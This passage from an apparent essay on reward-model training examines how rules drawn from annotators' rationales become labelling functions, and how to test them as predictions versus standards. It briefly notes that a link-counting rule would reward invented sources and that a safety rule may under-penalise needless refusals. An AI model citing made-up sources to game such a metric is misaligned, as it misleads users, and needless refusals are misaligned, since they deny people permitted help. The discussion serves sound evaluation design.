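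Endorsement has to mean more than agreeing with one's own last answer, though. The annotator who praised the false claim about Lucifer seemed to endorse it too. *Aligning to Illusions* also cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices changed what they later preferred. A better test would show annotators the rule's votes on new pairs, including pairs where it contradicts their first choice. They could then keep the rule, reject it or add an exception.

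### Predicting choices and stating a standard

A rule can be a prediction about what people will choose, such as "People usually pick the response with more headings", or a standard for what they should get, such as "An answer about medicine should cite a source". Both kinds can become labelling functions, but they need different tests.

A predictive rule should match the choices of new annotators on new pairs, and do so better than length alone. It doesn't matter whether anyone gave the rule as a reason or approves of it. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because annotators don't always repeat their own choices.

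*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question. The model receives a reward of +1 if its rubric gives a higher score to the report that a majority of at least three experts preferred, and −1 otherwise. A language model separately rewards rubrics for coherence and coverage. Accuracy on new pairs can show that the rubrics predict expert choices, but it can't show that the experts would accept each criterion. Lv and colleagues note that their measures don't directly audit every item.

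If a rule is meant as a standard, the people responsible for the chatbot should still endorse it after examining its votes, and independent reviewers should reach similar verdicts when they apply it. The program must also measure what the standard describes. For example, a rule that counts links would reward an invented source. Testing it on two responses that differ only in whether the source is real would reveal this.

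Disagreement with human labels isn't enough reason to reject a rule. In Movva and colleagues' audit, Chatbot Arena voters often preferred unsafe answers to refusals, so a sound safety rule would have disagreed with many of those votes. Low agreement is still a reason to read the pairs, because the rule may penalise needless refusals too little.

Testing a standard only by how well it predicts preferences can make it worse, as Liu and Wang found when they trained their rubric writer further to match preference labels. A label model can also undermine a standard by giving it little weight if it conflicts with most of the other rules. A team that wants to enforce the standard should apply it separately, for example by rejecting responses that fail it before merging the other rules' votes.

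An annotator's rationale may not show which kind of rule it supports. "It cites its sources" could describe something the annotator happened to like or something they think every such answer should do. The team can test which it is by showing the annotator a pair in which the response without sources is better in every other way.
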